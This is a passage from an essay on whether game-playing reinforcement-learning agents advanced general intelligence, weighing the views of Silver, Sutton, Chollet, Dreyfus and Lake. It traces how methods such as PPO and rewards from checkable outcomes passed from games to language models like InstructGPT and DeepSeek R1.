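Silver has since left DeepMind to try that. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that Silver's London company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion. Three of the six new co-founders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II. Huang and Lin, whose firm Sequoia has invested in the company, describe the planned system in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as a "superlearner" that will have no pretraining and will discover everything through its own experience, starting with basic motor skills.

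Sutton has also started a company, Oak Lab. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reported in July that Sutton had left Keen, game programmer John Carmack's company, to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, recorded with co-founder Khurram Javed, Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He considers catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, "totally curable".

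The two founders also describe what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant updating. If they are right, this is an argument against relying on games, because an agent could master every simulator its designers built and still be unprepared for the real world.

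Some researchers share their view of what is missing but would keep the pretraining. Oriol Vinyals, who worked on AlphaStar and now co-leads Google's Gemini project, says in ifeng's *对话Gemini负责人* (2026), a Chinese version of a podcast interview, that language models have absorbed most of what people have written down. Vinyals thinks they still lack the ability to keep learning from real experience, and would rather give a model a memory resembling a set of files than train separate weights for each user. The agents in Minecraft and ARC-AGI-3 already used notes in much this way.

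Investment and hiring are evidence that people take Silver and Sutton's programme seriously, but not that it will work. An agent that became broadly capable without pretraining would be much stronger evidence for their position than any result from games so far.

### Can practice buy skill without intelligence?

Chollet's objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* goes back to the definition he gives there:

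1. Given enough practice or enough built-in knowledge, a system can become highly skilled at a fixed task without being good at learning anything else.
2. Game-playing agents have had almost unlimited practice.
3. Their skill is therefore not evidence of intelligence.

The first premise is easy to see in tic-tac-toe, which has only 5,478 possible positions. A program could try them all, store the best move for each, and never lose, yet it would be useless on a board with one more row. Nobody can make such a table for Go, so AlphaGo Zero had to generalise from the positions it had seen. But Blüml and colleagues' results on simplified Atari games suggest that much of what deep networks learn can be nearly as tied to the original game as such a table would be.

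The best reply is that practice can also produce the ability to learn. AdA practised for the equivalent of about 420 years, and could then work out the rules of new tasks within minutes. People are also heavily prepared, by childhood and by evolution. Heavy practice therefore doesn't prove that an agent lacks intelligence, but it does make skill at the practised game poor evidence either way. This is why Chollet asks for tests on tasks that are new to both the agent and its developers.

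Astra passed such a test in 2026, completing nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's hidden games, usually in fewer moves than the human baseline. Its skill cannot have come from practising those games, because it had never practised them. The result weakens Chollet's argument as an objection to current AI models, but not to DQN or AlphaZero.

An agent's skill at a new game may still come from practice elsewhere. Chollet's formula accounts for this by dividing the credit for a skill by the sum of prior knowledge and experience. Suppose two agents become equally good at a new game. One starts with 990 units of relevant knowledge and needs 10 units of experience, while the other starts with none and needs 1,000. The formula gives them the same credit because both totals are 1,000, whereas counting only experience in the new game would make the first agent look a hundred times as efficient.

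Nobody can calculate these quantities for Astra. Chollet's measure counts knowledge only if it helps with the task, and the designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to minimise the knowledge that would help. Astra is therefore less likely to score low on his measure, unless it had practised on many similar games. Even then, the practice would have produced an ability to deal with unfamiliar rules, which is much closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence than skill at one game is.

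### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that early success does not imply eventual success. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he credits this idea to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The argument is that solving an easy part of a problem counts as progress toward the whole only if the same approach can also deal with the hard parts, and that games leave out the hard parts, such as common sense and deciding what matters in an open-ended situation, so success at games is no evidence of progress toward general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared claims of such progress to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the Moon.

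In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes four fallacies that lead people to expect too much of AI. The first is that progress on a narrow task is a step toward general intelligence. The second is that what is hard for people must be hard for machines. DeepMind had described Go as one of the most challenging of domains. Mitchell replies that it may be challenging for people, but that charades, which children can play, is harder for machines because it requires a player to understand gestures, culture and what other people are likely to know.

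Deep Blue fits Dreyfus's description, since its hand-tuned evaluation of chess positions was no help with language or even Go. Silver and Sutton in effect concede Dreyfus's point about the game agents of the 2010s. More practice at Atari or Go did not bring those agents any closer to holding a conversation.

However, the argument shows only that the inference is unreliable, not that a particular step leads nowhere. That can be judged only by what comes later. RL has been used outside games, and Dharna and colleagues list its uses in running data centres, controlling plasma in fusion reactors and designing computer chips. These are also fairly well-defined problems with measurable results, so Dreyfus would not have been surprised. The use of RL to train language models is a more serious counterexample, because those models can deal with language, common knowledge and vaguely described tasks.

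The results of 2026 therefore weaken the second premise as it applies to methods. Learning by trial and error did help produce much broader abilities, though only after other researchers had contributed training on text. The warning about inference still applies, including to the new results. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 does not guarantee that the same approach will work with other people, in real time or on tasks without a definite end.

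### The case for built-in knowledge

Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman made an influential version of the case for built-in knowledge in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017):

1. People learn new games quickly because they already understand objects, simple physics and the goals of others, and use this to build models of how a game works.
2. Agents that start without such knowledge need far more practice and adapt poorly to new goals.
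3. Designers who want machines that learn as people do should therefore build in these foundations.

One of Lake and colleagues' examples is Frostbite, the Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DQN had about 924 hours of practice, almost 500 times as much as the human player it was compared with. They also point out that a person who knows the game can immediately play it for a different purpose, such as getting the lowest possible score, touching every ice floe exactly once, or finishing each level at the last possible moment. DQN's network estimates the return for only one purpose, so it would need new training for each of these.

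DeepMind had presented its AlphaGo Zero work as learning from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus replied that people had supplied the tree search, the rules and a network suited to a board. He argued that if even the best example of learning from scratch contained so much human design, researchers should stop treating built-in structure as cheating and study which kinds are useful. He suggested ten, including representations of objects, places and causes.

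The best-known reply is Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises it as arguing that the biggest advances come from machines that improve themselves with massive computing power and little built-in knowledge. Some evidence from games supports this. AlphaZero did without the board symmetries that AlphaGo Zero had used, and the Sokoban agent learned to plan without a planning procedure. The Duck's team found that its hand-designed tools made the model play worse.

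Sutton allows that innate knowledge can be necessary. The 2021 paper cites a newborn gazelle that has to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions. Silver and colleagues argue that agents with richer and longer lives rely more on learning, because no designer or genome could supply all the knowledge they need in advance.

However, Atari agents that received a list of objects coped better with changed games than most agents that saw only pixels. Blüml and colleagues add that an expert usually has to adapt such agents to each kind of game, whereas DQN needs no such expertise. This requirement helps to explain why most researchers preferred pixels despite the weaker generalisation.

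*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) took built-in knowledge much further. Its program has no neural network. It uses built-in detectors for basic patterns to guide a search for short programs that reproduce the examples in a puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the static predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, for $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53% on that contest's leaderboard. Built-in knowledge can evidently save a lot of computation, though the program's own score is low.

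The results of 2026 support the first premise and weaken the conclusion. Language models with some knowledge of walls and keys needed far fewer actions in ARC-AGI-3 than StochasticGoose, which started with no knowledge of games. But the models had acquired this knowledge mostly by predicting text, and partly from images, rather than from a theory of objects or causes written in by hand. Critics of Lake and colleagues could count that as a victory for learning. The argument still applies to agents without such training, including the one Silver plans to build.

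### What passed from games to language models

The third view, based on the history of the training methods, is that games contributed methods but the agents themselves were a dead end. Plaat gives a related account of game research moving from methods designed for one problem "towards somewhat more general intelligence". How far the third view is right depends on which methods language-model developers adopted.

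The clearest link between game-playing agents and language models is policy-gradient training, which makes actions more likely if they led to better results than expected. Ronald Williams published the basic rule in 1992, and although it did not originate in games, they became one of the main settings where researchers developed and tested it. OpenAI introduced PPO, a policy-gradient method, in 2017 and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. It used PPO to train the hide-and-seek agents and OpenAI Five, and in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to give answers that people preferred.

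PPO limits how much one round of training can change the policy. If an agent gave an action a probability of 0.20 and the action turned out well, training with a typical setting rewards raising that probability only up to 0.24. The agent then has to collect new experience before training raises it further. PPO works the same way whether the action is a button press or the next word of an answer, so it could be transferred from games to language models with few changes.

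A second link is learning from outcomes that a computer can check. AlphaGo Zero's only reward was whether it won. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 models in 2025 largely by checking whether their final answers to mathematics and programming problems were correct. It used a descendant of PPO that has the model answer each question several times and calculates

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

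If one of four answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to reason as it did in the right answer. DeepSeek reported that the score of its first version, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on a mathematics competition without the model being shown any worked solutions in this stage. Silver and Sutton quote the developers' statement that "we simply provide it with the right incentives".

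Search transferred less completely from games to other problems. The Decoder describes AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, as a pretrained language model combined with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more. A proof checker replaced the rules of Go, because it could determine with certainty whether a step was legal and whether the proof was complete. AlphaProof reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

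DeepSeek tried applying the kind of tree search that AlphaGo used to ordinary language, and listed it among its unsuccessful attempts. A Go position has at most 361 moves, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of word fragments at every step, and a half-finished argument is much harder to evaluate than a Go position. DeepSeek's R1 model instead learned to write out longer lines of reasoning, in which it could try an approach, then backtrack to correct a mistake.

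### What text supplied

These methods would have achieved little with an untrained language model. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is three word fragments long and the model chooses each one at random from 50,000. Its chance of being right is 1 in 125 trillion, so it would practically never receive a reward to learn from. A pretrained model that is right once in ten attempts is rewarded often enough to learn from the start. Pretraining on human videos had solved the same problem for VPT in Minecraft.

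Silver and Sutton describe how human data replaced parts of RL. Knowledge from text reduced the need to explore, and human judgments of an answer replaced the agent's own estimates of future reward. Reasoning in human language made it less important to learn a model of the world and to divide long tasks into stages. Silver and Sutton see this change as a loss as well as a gain, because these parts had allowed game agents to go beyond human knowledge.

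The historical record therefore mostly supports the third view, that games contributed only methods. The networks trained on Atari, Go and hide-and-seek were not the starting point for language models, but the procedures used to train them were later applied to language models. In experiments with small text games, however, playing made some language models better at mathematics. The improvement was often small, depended on the model, and appeared in networks that had already learned mathematics from text.
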